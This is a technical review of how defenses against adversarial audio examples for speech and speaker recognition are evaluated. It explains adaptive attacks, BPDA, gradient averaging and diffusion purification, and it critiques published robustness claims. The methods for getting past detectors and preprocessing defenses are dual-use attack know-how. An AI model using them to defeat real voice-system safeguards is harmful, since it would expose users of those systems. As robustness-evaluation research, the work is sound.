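| Multi-precision hybrid | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB | 16 to 20 dB |

PVP alone now does no better than guessing, and the attacker needed almost no extra noise to defeat it. The hybrids no longer detect well either, but the attack on them was much louder, and Pizarro and colleagues conclude that a person would easily hear it. They are surely right about the attack at −0.5 dB, where the average frame contains slightly more noise than speech.

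Whether an attacker needs that much noise is another matter. The fixed attack ran for 4,000 steps and the adaptive attack for 1,000, although the adaptive attack had the harder problem. A longer search might have found quieter perturbations, so the last column gives an upper bound on the price of these results. (For DistriBlock and the joint-score hybrid, the price is for partial evasion, since both still did better than chance.)

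The attack on the hybrids is also hard to check. Pizarro and colleagues print only one adaptive objective, the one above, and it has no entropy term, although DistriBlock and both hybrids measure entropy. On the FP32 model, the noise ranged from 18 dB to −0.5 dB depending on the detector. A single objective would have produced much the same examples for all four detectors, so the attacks on the entropy-based ones presumably included an additional term. Without knowing its form and weight, readers cannot tell whether the remaining AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70 reflects a real obstacle to the attack or a badly balanced loss, which is the problem that made image detectors look robust in 2017.

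The fixed attack also gave a misleading ranking. It put the joint-score hybrid first, but under the adaptive attacks DistriBlock by itself had a higher AUROC than the hybrid. The adaptive attack on DistriBlock was also quieter, so these AUROCs don't show which detector is better. To compare the two, an evaluator would have to hold the noise level constant and measure detection, or hold detection constant and measure the noise level.

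*DistriBlock* had tested its detector against its own adaptive attacks in 2023, with better results. The detector either still caught the attacks with high accuracy, or the attacks were so noisy that comparing transcripts before and after a noise filter exposed them. The AUROC of 0.68 to 0.70 at about 15 dB was measured on different models with a different attack, so it does not directly contradict the earlier results, but it does suggest that they depended on the attack.

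### Temporal dependency

The speech detector that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 checks a partial transcript against the full one. Yang and colleagues had measured an AUROC of about 0.93 for it against fixed Carlini–Wagner attacks when cutting the clip in half. In 2019, *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, which presented an attack on speech recognition and voice identification, called the detector the only method designed specifically to detect adversarial audio.

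They also tried three adaptive attacks, and the ways in which these failed are instructive. In the segment attack they perturbed only the first part of the clip, and it worked on 2% of recordings. In the concatenation attack they perturbed the two parts separately and joined them, which failed because the joined clip no longer transcribed as the pieces had. Neither attack asked for the result the attacker actually needs, a full clip and a first part that agree. The combination attack did, by adding the two losses:

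$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\big(L(x+\delta,\, t) + L((x+\delta)_k,\, t_k)\big)$$

where the subscript k means the first k of the clip or of the target text. It did much better, as these AUROC figures for the WER version of the detector show.

| Cut points used in the attack | Detector cuts at 1/2 | Detector cuts at 2/3 | Detector cuts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.889 |
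| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.785 |

An attacker who knows the cut point nearly defeats the detector. With CER in place of WER, the AUROC for a known cut at one half is 0.518. Yang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the method resists adaptive attacks, because the cut can be placed at random between 20% and 80% of the clip. A random cut is a fair defense, since the attacker cannot know it in advance. But attacking three cut points instead of one already lowered the AUROC of the random-cut detector from 0.889 to 0.785, and they could have taken this as a reason to try a better attack. The later attack by Tramèr and colleagues also used only three cut points, and it always got past the detector.

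Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, evaded the detector without including it in their objective. They optimized only for the whole clip to produce the target, and limited the change to each sample to 20% of that sample's value. Silent samples therefore cannot change, and the perturbation follows the shape of the speech. When they cut one such clip in half, its transcript went from "please delete the last transaction record" to "please delete the last", as it would for genuine speech. The detector's AUROC was 0.524 at that cut and ranged from 0.573 to 0.770 at other cut points.

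Their comparison with the ordinary attack is less reliable. The figures they list for it at one half are identical to the ones Yang and colleagues reported for LibriSpeech, and were probably taken from that paper, although Zhang and colleagues attacked a different recognizer, Wav2letter+. The 0.524 doesn't depend on this comparison. It is worrying for anyone who relies on fixed attacks, because the attack that produced it would have run the same way if the detector had never existed. The detector had recognized a pattern specific to one attack algorithm. Later that year, Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, reported another attack that greatly reduced detection by explicitly controlling temporal dependency.

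None of this is visible in a fixed-attack score. Three separate groups had bypassed temporal dependency six years before Pizarro and colleagues included it as a baseline in 2026, yet it still looked like a respectable detector, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.96 against fixed attacks on English speech.

### A codec setting that depended on the attack

Fixed attacks can also mislead a defender who is only choosing a setting for a defense. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) examines neural codecs, which compress audio with a trained network, as a way to remove perturbations before recognition. The codec turns the waveform into vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Each additional codebook encodes the error left by the previous ones. Speech is rough with few codebooks, and adding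 more preserves more detail, including detail that the attacker added.

The fixed attack was untargeted PGD, which uses its whole perturbation limit instead of stopping at the boundary, but the codecs still removed most of its effect. At a limit of 0.001, with waveform values between −1 and 1, the attack raised the word error rate (WER) of the Whisper recognizer from 5% to 38%. WER was 9% when the audio first passed through the codec Mimi, and 20% with MP3 compression. WER was often lowest at an intermediate number of codebooks, so a defender would naturally choose one.

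Prescott and colleagues then attacked the codec and the recognizer together. Choosing the nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient, so they first used a standard substitute that treats the codec as if it left the audio unchanged. This attack failed to optimize, since its loss barely moved, and the failure made the codecs look even better than before. At a limit of 0.005, where PGD raised the undefended WER to 77%, the three neural codecs kept it at about 7%.

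Their other attack, SoftVQ-PGD, replaces the choice of a single entry with a weighted average during the search:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r - e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_l \exp(-\|r - e_l\|^2/\tau)}$$

Here r is the vector to encode, the e's are the codebook entries, and lowering the temperature τ gives more weight to the nearest entry. If two entries lie at squared distances of 1 and 2, their weights are 73% and 27% at τ = 1, while the nearer one gets more than 99.9% at τ = 0.1. The attack lowers τ from near 1, where the gradient can guide it towards another entry, to 0.1, where the approximation is close to the real codec. The final test always uses the real codec.

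SoftVQ-PGD substantially raised word error rate (WER) at low and intermediate numbers of codebooks. The advantage of the best intermediate setting largely disappeared, and in many cases adding codebooks lowered WER or made no difference. A defender who had tuned the codec against fixed PGD would therefore have chosen a setting for an advantage that mostly vanished under the new attack. The experiment covers only untargeted attacks on two small recognizers, and Prescott and colleagues did not tune the temperature schedule for each codec, so a stronger attack may exist. The experiment also shows that an adaptive attack can still overstate a defense's robustness. The standard substitute took the codec into account, but it made the codec look more robust than the attack that ignored it did.

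### How common adaptive testing is

By 2020, nearly all papers on image defenses included an adaptive attack. Speech had far fewer defenses. A survey by Abdullah and colleagues that year listed five, and recorded one as effective against adaptive attackers, one as effective only against non-adaptive attackers, and three as giving no information. These labels record whether a defense worked, not whether anyone tested it against adaptive attacks. Temporal dependency was labeled effective only against non-adaptive attackers, but the paper proposing it included three adaptive attacks. So at least two of the five had some adaptive test. Four of the five try to distinguish a live speaker from a loudspeaker, so only one is relevant to the attacks discussed here.

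More recent evaluations do include adaptive attacks. *DistriBlock* used them in 2023, as did the query-based defense described below, and both 2026 studies also used them. Pizarro and colleagues state that all existing detectors are vulnerable to such attacks. Four papers are too few to establish a trend, and all four concern speech recognizers, so they don't show how developers test defenses for audio-language models, which respond to spoken prompts directly.

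Researchers still test defenses more against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. Pizarro and colleagues report detection scores against fixed attacks for fifteen models, including Whisper and other transformers, but scores against adaptive attacks for only three, all German CTC models. Their abstract nevertheless lists "resistance to adaptive threats" among the results.

### Attackers who do not know about the defense

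Defenders can reasonably cite Abdullah and colleagues, who point out that the internals of Alexa and Siri are trade secrets, so attackers rarely have white-box access to the systems people use. Using a copy to develop the attack is also difficult, because gradient-based audio attacks rarely transfer to another recognizer, even one trained with the same architecture, data and random seed. Abdullah and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on attacks that already work without inside knowledge.

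This is a good argument about access to the weights. It is weaker as an argument about knowledge of the defense, which may take only a guess. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks*, built a defense for just this setting. An attacker without the weights has to send the recognizer many slightly different versions of the same clip. The defense keeps acoustic fingerprints of the last 75 queries and raises an alarm when a new one resembles them too closely. It detected four known attacks at rates of 82.5% to 98%. (Three of these were white-box attacks, which someone with the weights could run at home without sending a query.)

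Guo and colleagues say these figures hold only for attackers unaware of the defense. They then tested fake queries by mixing unrelated clips into the attack. When half the queries were fake, detection ranged from 33% to 84%, and when 60% were fake, it fell to between 0% and 5.4%. At 60%, the attacker sends two and a half times as many queries in total but needs no knowledge of the model, only a suspicion that someone is comparing the queries. Guo and colleagues nevertheless state in their list of contributions that fake queries cannot evade the defense.

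An attacker who knows nothing of the defense may still have reasons to make an example more robust. A command played through a loudspeaker has to survive the room and the microphone, so some attackers add noise during the search for an example. The added robustness does not necessarily defeat a defense. Yang and colleagues tested 25 examples from CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music and can work over the air, and rounding and median filtering each cut recognition of the commands from 100% to 4%. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about uninformed attackers should still include such examples, along with ordinary ones whose perturbations are a few decibels louder than they need to be to succeed.

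Testing a defense against a fixed attack can support a claim only about particular recordings. For PVP, the claim would be that 83% of Carlini–Wagner examples built for an English CTC model in FP32, at a segmental SNR of about 19 dB, no longer produce the attacker's exact sentence when the model runs in BF16. That is useful to an operator who expects people to replay published examples, but not once an attacker guesses that the number format might change and adds two more terms to the loss.

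## Preprocessing that hides the gradient

To attack a recognizer together with its preprocessing, an attacker needs to know how the loss changes with the original waveform. Let g be the preprocessing, f the recognizer and z = g(x + δ) the audio that the recognizer actually receives. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\delta L = J_g(x+\delta)^\top \, \nabla_z L$$

where $J_g$ holds the derivative of every output sample with respect to every input sample. The recognizer supplies the factor $\nabla_z L$ as usual, so any new difficulty comes from $J_g$.

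Filtering and simple resampling are linear, so their derivatives are constant and easy to compute. Quantization has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. MP3 and similar codecs convert short frames to frequencies, discard what listeners are unlikely to hear and round the rest. These codecs usually run as compiled code that automatic differentiation cannot trace. Vocoder-style resynthesis reduces speech to a compact description and generates a new waveform from it. This process has a derivative, but computing it may mean working through dozens of repeated steps.

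### Rounding one sample

Suppose a defense rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 512:

$$Q(x) = 512 \cdot \operatorname{round}(x/512)$$

Rounding audio samples to the nearest multiple of 512 turns every value between 256 and 768 into 512. The derivative at a sample value of 700 is therefore zero, so a gradient attack never moves that sample.

The straight-through estimator replaces this zero with one. If the recognizer's gradient shows that a larger value would help the attacker, the attack raises the original sample as if there were no rounding. In steps of 10, the sample goes from 700 to 710, 720 and so on. The first six steps don't change the output, but they accumulate, and the seventh takes the sample to 770, which rounds to 1,024. A total change of 70 at the input therefore changes the output by 512.

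Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) generalizes this. It needs a differentiable stand-in ĝ for the preprocessing, and each iteration goes as follows:

1. Run the real preprocessing to get z = g(x + δ).
2. Run the recognizer on z, compute the loss for the target text, and backpropagate as far as z. Call the resulting gradient v.
3. Pass v back through the stand-in, which gives $u = J_{\hat g}(x+\delta)^\top v$.
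4. Move δ a small step against u, and project it back inside the limit.
5. Check with the real preprocessing whether the attack has succeeded.

If the stand-in is the identity, ĝ(x) = x, then u = v and BPDA reduces to the straight-through estimator. The forward pass must still use the real preprocessing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes was either useless or many times less effective. It also notes that BPDA often takes more iterations than an ordinary attack because each step is only approximately right.

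In 2018, Carlini and Wagner made adversarial recordings that survive MP3 compression, with about 15 dB more distortion, by treating the gradient of the compression step as the identity. They noted that individual gradient steps are probably wrong but useful in aggregate. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) still proposed MP3 as a defense, based on tests with adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step.

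### When the identity is too crude

The identity function is a good stand-in for the preprocessing if the output samples, and not just the way they sound, are nearly the same as the input.

A crude form of resampling replaces each of two neighboring samples with their average. Suppose the attacker gains 3 for each unit added to the first output sample and loses 1 for each unit added to the second. Raising either input by one unit raises both outputs by half a unit, for a gain of (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the attacker should raise both inputs. But if the attacker computes the gradient as though the resampling were the identity, the gradient is +3 for the first input and −1 for the second. An attack that uses only the signs then raises the first input by 10 and lowers the second by 10, so the average and both outputs stay the same.

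A delay too short to hear can do more damage. At 16,000 samples per second, a 1,000 Hz tone repeats every 16 samples. If a codec delays the audio by eight samples, or half a millisecond, approximating the codec with the identity matches each peak of the tone with a trough, so every step at that frequency goes in exactly the wrong direction.

Linear predictive coding (LPC), an old method of speech compression, is worse still. It models each sample as a weighted sum of the previous p samples plus a remainder:

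$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k \, x(n-k) + e(n)$$

The weights $a_k$ roughly describe the shape of the vocal tract. An encoder computes them for each short window and discards the remainder e(n). A decoder then resynthesizes the speech by feeding random noise through the same weights. The words remain intelligible, but the new samples have no simple relation to the original ones.

Hussain and colleagues tried the identity on LPC while testing their detector, WaveGuard, and the attack failed completely. They let it change each sample by up to 2,000 on the 16-bit scale, and then by up to 16,000. Both times, the detector had an AUROC of 1.0 and the error rate between the resynthesized audio's transcript and the target was 85%. A typical clip peaked below 16,000, so an attacker with the higher limit could have replaced the clip altogether, and no defense can be that good against such an attacker.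 Hussain and colleagues recognized that their attack was at fault and built a better one.

### WaveGuard

WaveGuard compares a recording's transcripts before and after a transform, and Hussain and colleagues tested it with five transforms:

- Quantization keeps six bits per sample, which leaves 64 levels spaced 1,024 apart.
- Resampling reduces the rate from 16 kHz to 6 kHz and interpolates back.
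- Filtering weakens the highest and lowest frequencies, with cutoffs that depend on the recording.
- Mel inversion reduces the audio to 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as the ear separates pitch, and discards the phase, which records where each wave is in its cycle. It then estimates the missing detail and rebuilds a waveform.
- LPC keeps 20 weights for each 25-millisecond window.

The evaluation used 100 recordings from Common Voice. Against the fixed Carlini–Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, every transform had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. An untargeted attack that adds the same perturbation to every recording was a little harder to detect, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97. If the evaluation had ended there, all five transforms would have looked about equally good.

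For the adaptive attack, they asked for the target text t on both paths:

$$\min_\delta \; L(x+\delta,\, t) + L(g(x+\delta),\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_n |\delta_n| \le \epsilon$$

Using the identity on the backward pass was good enough for quantization and filtering. It worked for resampling only with a lot of noise and didn't work for mel inversion or LPC, so differentiable versions of these three were written and used instead. The attack ran for 5,000 steps. Each time both transcripts matched the target exactly, it reduced the limit by a fifth and continued.

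The table shows the results. The two success columns give the share of clips that produced the exact target.

| Transform | Starting limit | Mean final peak of the perturbation | Success on original audio | Success on transformed audio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | 100% | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantization | 500 | 215 | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
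| Resampling | 500 | 342 | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

Filtering, quantization and resampling failed at a limit of 500. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the two transcripts of an adversarial recording agreed more closely than those of ordinary speech. Filtering barely raised the average peak perturbation the attacker needed, from 81 for the undefended recognizer to 92.

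Mel inversion and LPC withstood perturbations with a peak of 500 but failed at 4,000. Hussain and colleagues conclude that transforms based on a perceptual description of speech are more robust than simple ones, even against an attacker who knows exactly how they work. They acknowledge that both eventually fail, but only with noise that people can clearly hear. They also amplified perturbations made for the undefended recognizer. The AUROC was still 0.99 at a peak of 8,000, so loudness alone doesn't defeat either transform.

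### Robust, or hard to optimize against?

With mel inversion at a limit of 500, only 34% of the original recordings produced the target before any transform. The attack on the undefended recognizer succeeded on every recording, with an average peak of 81. So perturbations that produce the target without a transform exist well within the limit, and the same basic method had found them, but with mel inversion in the objective the attack missed them for most recordings.

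This could reflect a real conflict, in which no perturbation below 500 produces the target on both paths and the attack ends in a compromise that works on neither. Or such a perturbation may exist, and the search failed to find it. The attack moves each sample according to the sign of the two gradients' sum, so when they disagree, the larger one sets the direction. If the original path pushes a sample up with a strength of 1 and the transformed path pushes it down with a strength of 3, the attack lowers it by the full step. Hussain and colleagues gave both losses a weight of 1 because they were of similar size, but similar losses can have gradients of very different sizes. Mel inversion rebuilds the phase by repeating the same calculation many times, which can make gradients vanish or explode.

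Some evidence suggests that the search did not fail completely. As the limit rose from 500 to 1,000 and then 4,000, the CER between the mel-inverted transcript and the target fell from 44% to 34% and then 8%. The identity attack on LPC showed no such progress. The gradients through the differentiable versions evidently helped the search, though perhaps not enough to find the quietest solution.

The theoretical case for mel inversion is less convincing. DeepSpeech already converts audio to mel-frequency coefficients, which discard phase and detail in much the same way, and this did not protect it from perturbations of 81. Reducing audio to a perceptual description is therefore not enough to stop an attack. Hussain and colleagues attribute the distortion to errors in estimating magnitudes and phases during reconstruction. Such errors could disrupt a finely tuned perturbation without making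 a robust one much harder to construct.

The figures at 4,000 also suggest that the attack found more solutions than the success column shows. At 500 and 1,000, where no clip succeeded on both paths, every perturbation used the whole limit. If the 69% of clips counted as failures at 4,000 had done the same, they alone would have brought the average peak to 2,760, but the reported average is 2,461. The filtering row has the same discrepancy. Some perturbations probably succeeded during the search and then missed the exact target by a letter or two in the final test, perhaps because of rounding when the audio was saved. Requiring a small margin during the search might have let them pass the final test.

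Hussain and colleagues tried three limits, but only one weighting, one step size and one number of steps. A few more experiments would show whether the attack failed because of the search. The simplest is to attack the transformed path alone. If that succeeded on most clips at a limit of 500 while the joint attack still failed, the objectives would probably conflict. If it failed too, the difficulty would lie in the transform or its gradient, not in the original path. Running ten times as many steps with several weightings would then show whether the result at 500 was stable.

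Measuring the angle between the two gradients during the search would also help. A cosine near −1 means that progress on one path undoes progress on the other. A cosine near 0 means that the gradients are nearly independent, so a better-balanced attack should be able to follow both. This is only local evidence, because the gradients can oppose each other at one point even if a solution exists further away.

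An evaluator can also test the attack on a clip built to have a known solution, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for image classifiers. The evaluator starts with a genuine recording u of the target phrase that the recognizer transcribes correctly both before and after mel inversion. The evaluator then adds a disturbance η, with a peak of at most 500, that makes the recognizer output something else in both cases, and runs the attack on u + η. The perturbation −η restores the genuine recording, so a solution is certain to exist within the limit. If the attack cannot find any solution, its failures on other clips are weak evidence of robustness. Unlike the image version, this test includes the decoding step.

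Until someone runs such tests, the values of 2,461 and 2,167 are best read as the noise that one attack needed, and therefore as upper bounds on how much an attacker needs. Later papers have sometimes treated them as minimums. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), which describes an audio test for telling people from bots, states that bypassing LPC and mel inversion requires distortions above 2,000. A survey, *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), repeats that these transforms strengthen defenses even in a fully white-box setting.

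No one appears to have published a later white-box attack on either transform. *Catch Me If You Can* (2021) tested a black-box attack against WaveGuard, but this does not show how little noise an attacker would need if they could optimize through mel inversion or LPC. The five years without a better attack offer little reassurance, because there is little sign that several groups tried to find one.

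### Twenty-two transforms for speaker recognition

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test on speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* compared 22 transforms under seven attacks, four white-box and three black-box. The transforms included rounding, smoothing, filters, seven codec settings and eight versions of a new method that compresses the recognizer's features. The main system had to tell ten people apart and identified the speaker correctly in 99.8% of 1,000 clean recordings. All attacks were untargeted, and most could change each sample by no more than 0.002 of full scale, or about 66 on the 16-bit scale.

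Chen and colleagues then made the attacks adaptive, using BPDA with the identity function for every transform without a usable derivative. This worked on quantization and on MP3 and AAC with a variable bit rate, but failed on the five codecs with a constant bit rate. Because the same approximation had broken all seven comparable image defenses, they present the failures as a difference between the audio and image fields. They write in their abstract that some non-differentiable transforms "remain effective against current promising evasion techniques".

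The techniques did fail. Whether the codecs were effective is a separate question, and we can answer much of it from the paper's own fixed attacks. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the paper's fixed PGD attacks at the limit of 0.002.

| Codec | Accuracy on clean speech | Lowest accuracy under fixed PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 88.6% | 13.7% |
| AMR | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| Speex | 93.8% | 1.7% |
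| AAC, constant bit rate | 92.7% | 0.3% |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4% | 0% |
| AAC, variable bit rate | 99.8% | 0% |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6% | 0% |

These are also upper bounds on robust accuracy against adaptive attackers. BPDA could not improve on the fixed attack against constant-rate MP3 because the fixed attack had already succeeded every time. Against Opus, the fixed attack left room for improvement but BPDA did no better, which is a warning sign that the adaptive attack is broken. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper and leave better gradient approximations to future work.

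They also ran a Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on perturbation size. With BPDA, it often succeeded against constant-rate AAC and MP3, at average SNRs of 32.7 and 34.7 dB. These perturbations were much louder than those against the undefended system, which averaged 53.0 dB, but quieter on average than those PGD produces at the 0.002 limit, which have an SNR of about 31.3 dB. Some may have exceeded 0.002 on individual samples, but it would still be hard to argue that the limit was too tight for BPDA to succeed.

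Chen and colleagues suggest that the identity failed because the codecs' output no longer lines up with the input in time. They found a much larger distance between the original and compressed audio at constant bit rates than at variable ones. But the identity may be a poor approximation of any heavy compression, whether the bit rate is constant or variable. Their constant-rate settings were 24 kbps for MP3 and 15 kbps for AAC, the lowest AAC rate they tried, while their variable-rate settings hardly affected accuracy on clean speech.

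Changing where an attack searches can also help, even without a better stand-in. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) used the identity as the stand-in for Opus in two attacks on audio-language models. One changed the waveform directly and never succeeded more than 26% of the time. The other searched among the sounds that a neural codec can represent, and succeeded 85.5% of the time on average at moderate bit rates. Because both used the same crude stand-in, the waveform attack's low success came from where it searched. The tasks and limits differ from those of Chen and colleagues, but the result shows that an attack's failure with the identity is weak evidence that Opus removes adversarial perturbations.

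Chen and colleagues ranked the codecs in the opposite order under black-box attacks. They used FAKEBOB, which estimates gradients by querying the system with noisy copies of a recording, and found that its adaptive version was less effective against variable-rate codecs than its non-adaptive version. They conclude that variable bit rates make codecs more resistant to adaptive black-box attacks. FAKEBOB's gradient estimates may well have become unreliable, but an attacker can still use the non-adaptive version, which left both variable-rate codecs with an accuracy of about a third.

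### When the limit does the work

In some cases the perturbation limit protects a transform, and a better gradient can't change that. Chen and colleagues rounded samples to multiples of 512 and let the attacker change each by up to 66. If sample values are spread evenly, only about a quarter lie close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it, and the rest round to the same value whatever the attacker does. The sample of 700 in the earlier example can't cross, since it needs a change of at least 68. BPDA still made quantization less effective by using the samples that can. Raising the limit to 256, which allows a perturbation about 12 dB louder, would let every sample reach a boundary. The rounding also lowered accuracy on clean speech from 99.8% to 86.8%.

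An evaluation's conclusion can depend heavily on the perturbation limit. At a limit of 0.002, the adaptive version of SirenAttack, a black-box attack that searches without gradients, was no better than the fixed version against smoothing, resampling and two filters. Chen and colleagues suspected that the limit was responsible and raised it tenfold. Accuracy under the adaptive attack was then 0% for smoothing and resampling, 16.3% for one filter and 42% for the other, compared with 43% to 58% under the fixed attack. The transforms had looked resistant only because SirenAttack is inefficient, since fixed PGD had already broken all four at 0.002.

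The most durable result in the study comes from combining feature compression with adversarial training. The compression starts from randomly chosen frames of speech, groups similar frames, and replaces each group with its average. Under adaptive PGD with 100 steps and 50 random draws per step, the combined defense kept an accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 53.8% for adversarial training alone. Chen and colleagues then strengthened their own attack without changing the defense or the perturbation limit. On a subset of 1,000 recordings, using 275 draws and smaller steps reduced the combined defense's accuracy to 60.6%, and smaller steps reduced adversarial training alone to 47.0%. The advantage shrank from about 32 points to 14. Adding more draws and steps no longer helped the attack, so the remaining 14 points are more credible than the original 32.

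## Testing defenses that use random noise or generative models

When a defense adds new random noise to every recording, the gradient an attacker computes with one noise sample is unreliable for the next, as it was for randomly resized images. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) again addresses this by averaging the gradient over many samples. Generative defenses are harder to test because they are both random and hard to differentiate, and averaging helps only with the randomness.

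### Averaging noisy gradients

Let ω stand for the defense's random choices and $g_\omega$ for the preprocessing they produce. The attacker wants a perturbation that works for most draws, so an untargeted attack maximizes the average loss and estimates its gradient from N draws:

$$\nabla_\delta \, \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[L(f(g_\omega(x+\delta)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\delta L(f(g_{\omega_i}(x+\delta)), y)$$

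The random error of this average is proportional to 1/√N. Suppose the true derivative for one audio sample is 0.2, and estimates from single draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. PGD uses only the sign of the derivative, so the average only needs to be positive. The third column of the table shows how often this happens, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution.

| Draws | Typical error | Chance of the right sign | Chance if the estimates average −0.1 |
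|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 58% | 46% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 79% | 34% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 98% | 16% |

An attack with one draw per step can still make progress. Over 100 steps, it moves this sample the right way about 58 times and the wrong way about 42 times, for a net gain of about 16 steps. Taking many small steps can therefore partly replace taking many draws per step.

The last column shows a case that averaging can't fix, in which the attacker has replaced part of the defense with a crude approximation, as in a badly chosen BPDA attack. The gradient estimates now average −0.1 instead of 0.2, so more draws make the attack more likely to step in the wrong direction. If an evaluator raises the number of draws and accuracy doesn't drop, the defense may be robust or the gradient estimates may be biased.

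### One draw against sixteen

*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, an earlier paper by Olivier and Raj, is unusual in reporting the effect of EOT separately. Their defense adds Gaussian noise to the audio, uses a DeepSpeech2 recognizer fine-tuned on noisy speech, and combines 16 transcripts by voting. They attacked it with 50 steps of untargeted PGD on 100 LibriSpeech recordings, with and without EOT, which averaged 16 gradients at each step. The table gives the WER, capped at 100%, for noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

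| SNR limit of the attack | Undefended | Defended, without EOT | Defended, with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 dB | 63% | 29% | 34% |
| 30 dB | 89% | 39% | 46% |
| 25 dB | 100% | 54% | 60% |
| 20 dB | 100% | 66% | 77% |
| 15 dB | 100% | 90% | 100% |

At 30 dB, the defense appears to lower WER by 50 points when the attack doesn't use EOT and by 43 points when it does. The noisy gradient therefore accounted for some of the apparent robustness but not most of it. The size of the effect is uncertain because Olivier and Raj give the figure at 20 dB as 77% in one table and 70% in another, a difference comparable to the effect.

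The comparison shows that one draw was too few, but it isn't enough to support their conclusion that the results reflect actual robustness and not obfuscated gradients. To show that 16 draws were enough, they would have had to try 64 or 100 and find no further increase. The feature-compression defense for speaker recognition lost 25 points of accuracy when the attack used more draws and smaller steps, so the robustness reported here might also fall under a stronger attack.

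A second version of the defense skips the fine-tuning and instead runs a noise-reduction filter on the noisy audio. At 15 dB this version had a WER of 83%, against 100% for the fine-tuned one, and the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a louder perturbation against it (an SNR of 5 dB instead of 8 dB). Olivier and Raj couldn't differentiate the filter, so they replaced it with the identity function when computing the attack's gradients, an approximation the fine-tuned version didn't need. The second version may be more robust, or the attack on it may have used worse gradients.

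### Backpropagating through a diffusion model

Diffusion purification also starts by adding noise. In the forward process, the defense mixes the suspect audio x with Gaussian noise z:

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\, z$$

The number of steps n sets how much noise the defense adds. If the first three steps add variances of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.024, which is about 12 times the largest change allowed under an attack limit of 0.002. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation but not the speech.

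The reverse process then removes noise in steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise in the current audio, and the defense subtracts part of that estimate and usually adds a little fresh noise before the next step. Using more steps removes stronger perturbations but also loses more of the original speech.

The forward process is easy to differentiate because it multiplies each input sample by a constant. The reverse process calls the network repeatedly, and ordinary backpropagation has to keep the intermediate results of every call in memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps for small images into 40 gigabytes. At about 2 gigabytes per step, a hundred steps would have needed around 200 gigabytes.

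The adjoint method avoids this by storing almost nothing. It treats purification as a differential equation and solves it backward to recover intermediate states as needed. In theory this gives the full gradient, but a numerical solver takes finite steps and doesn't retrace its path exactly. For example, with the equation dx/dt = −x and a step of 0.5, a solver starting at 1 moves to 0.5. On the way back, it uses the slope at 0.5 and arrives at 0.75, so the attack would compute the gradient at 0.75 instead of 1. With a step of 0.1 the solver returns to 0.99, so the error depends heavily on the step size.

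### AudioPure

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* used the adjoint method to attack its own defense, AudioPure. The classifier recognized ten spoken digits in clips of about a second, and AudioPure ran three diffusion steps on each waveform before passing it to the classifier. The table gives accuracy under 100-step PGD with two kinds of perturbation limit, and under the black-box attack FAKEBOB.

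| Defense | Clean speech | PGD, each sample limited to 0.002 | PGD, total norm limited to 0.253 | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Five simple transforms | 99–100% | 1% | 0% | 16–24% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

The simple transforms (smoothing, downsampling and filtering) all fell to 6% accuracy or less after only ten steps of PGD. AudioPure kept 84% under both limits, much more than adversarial training did. Its developers also ran several of the checks that earlier speech evaluations had skipped. Accuracy stopped falling after about 70 steps, and increasing the number of EOT draws hardly changed it.

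Both checks are useful, but a biased gradient would pass them too. PGD with full knowledge of AudioPure did only two points better than FAKEBOB, which has no access to gradients. The white-box attack's lead was 21 points against adversarial training and 20 points against the undefended classifier. The gap may be smaller for AudioPure because it leaves few adversarial examples for either attack to find, or because the gradient through the purifier was of little use.

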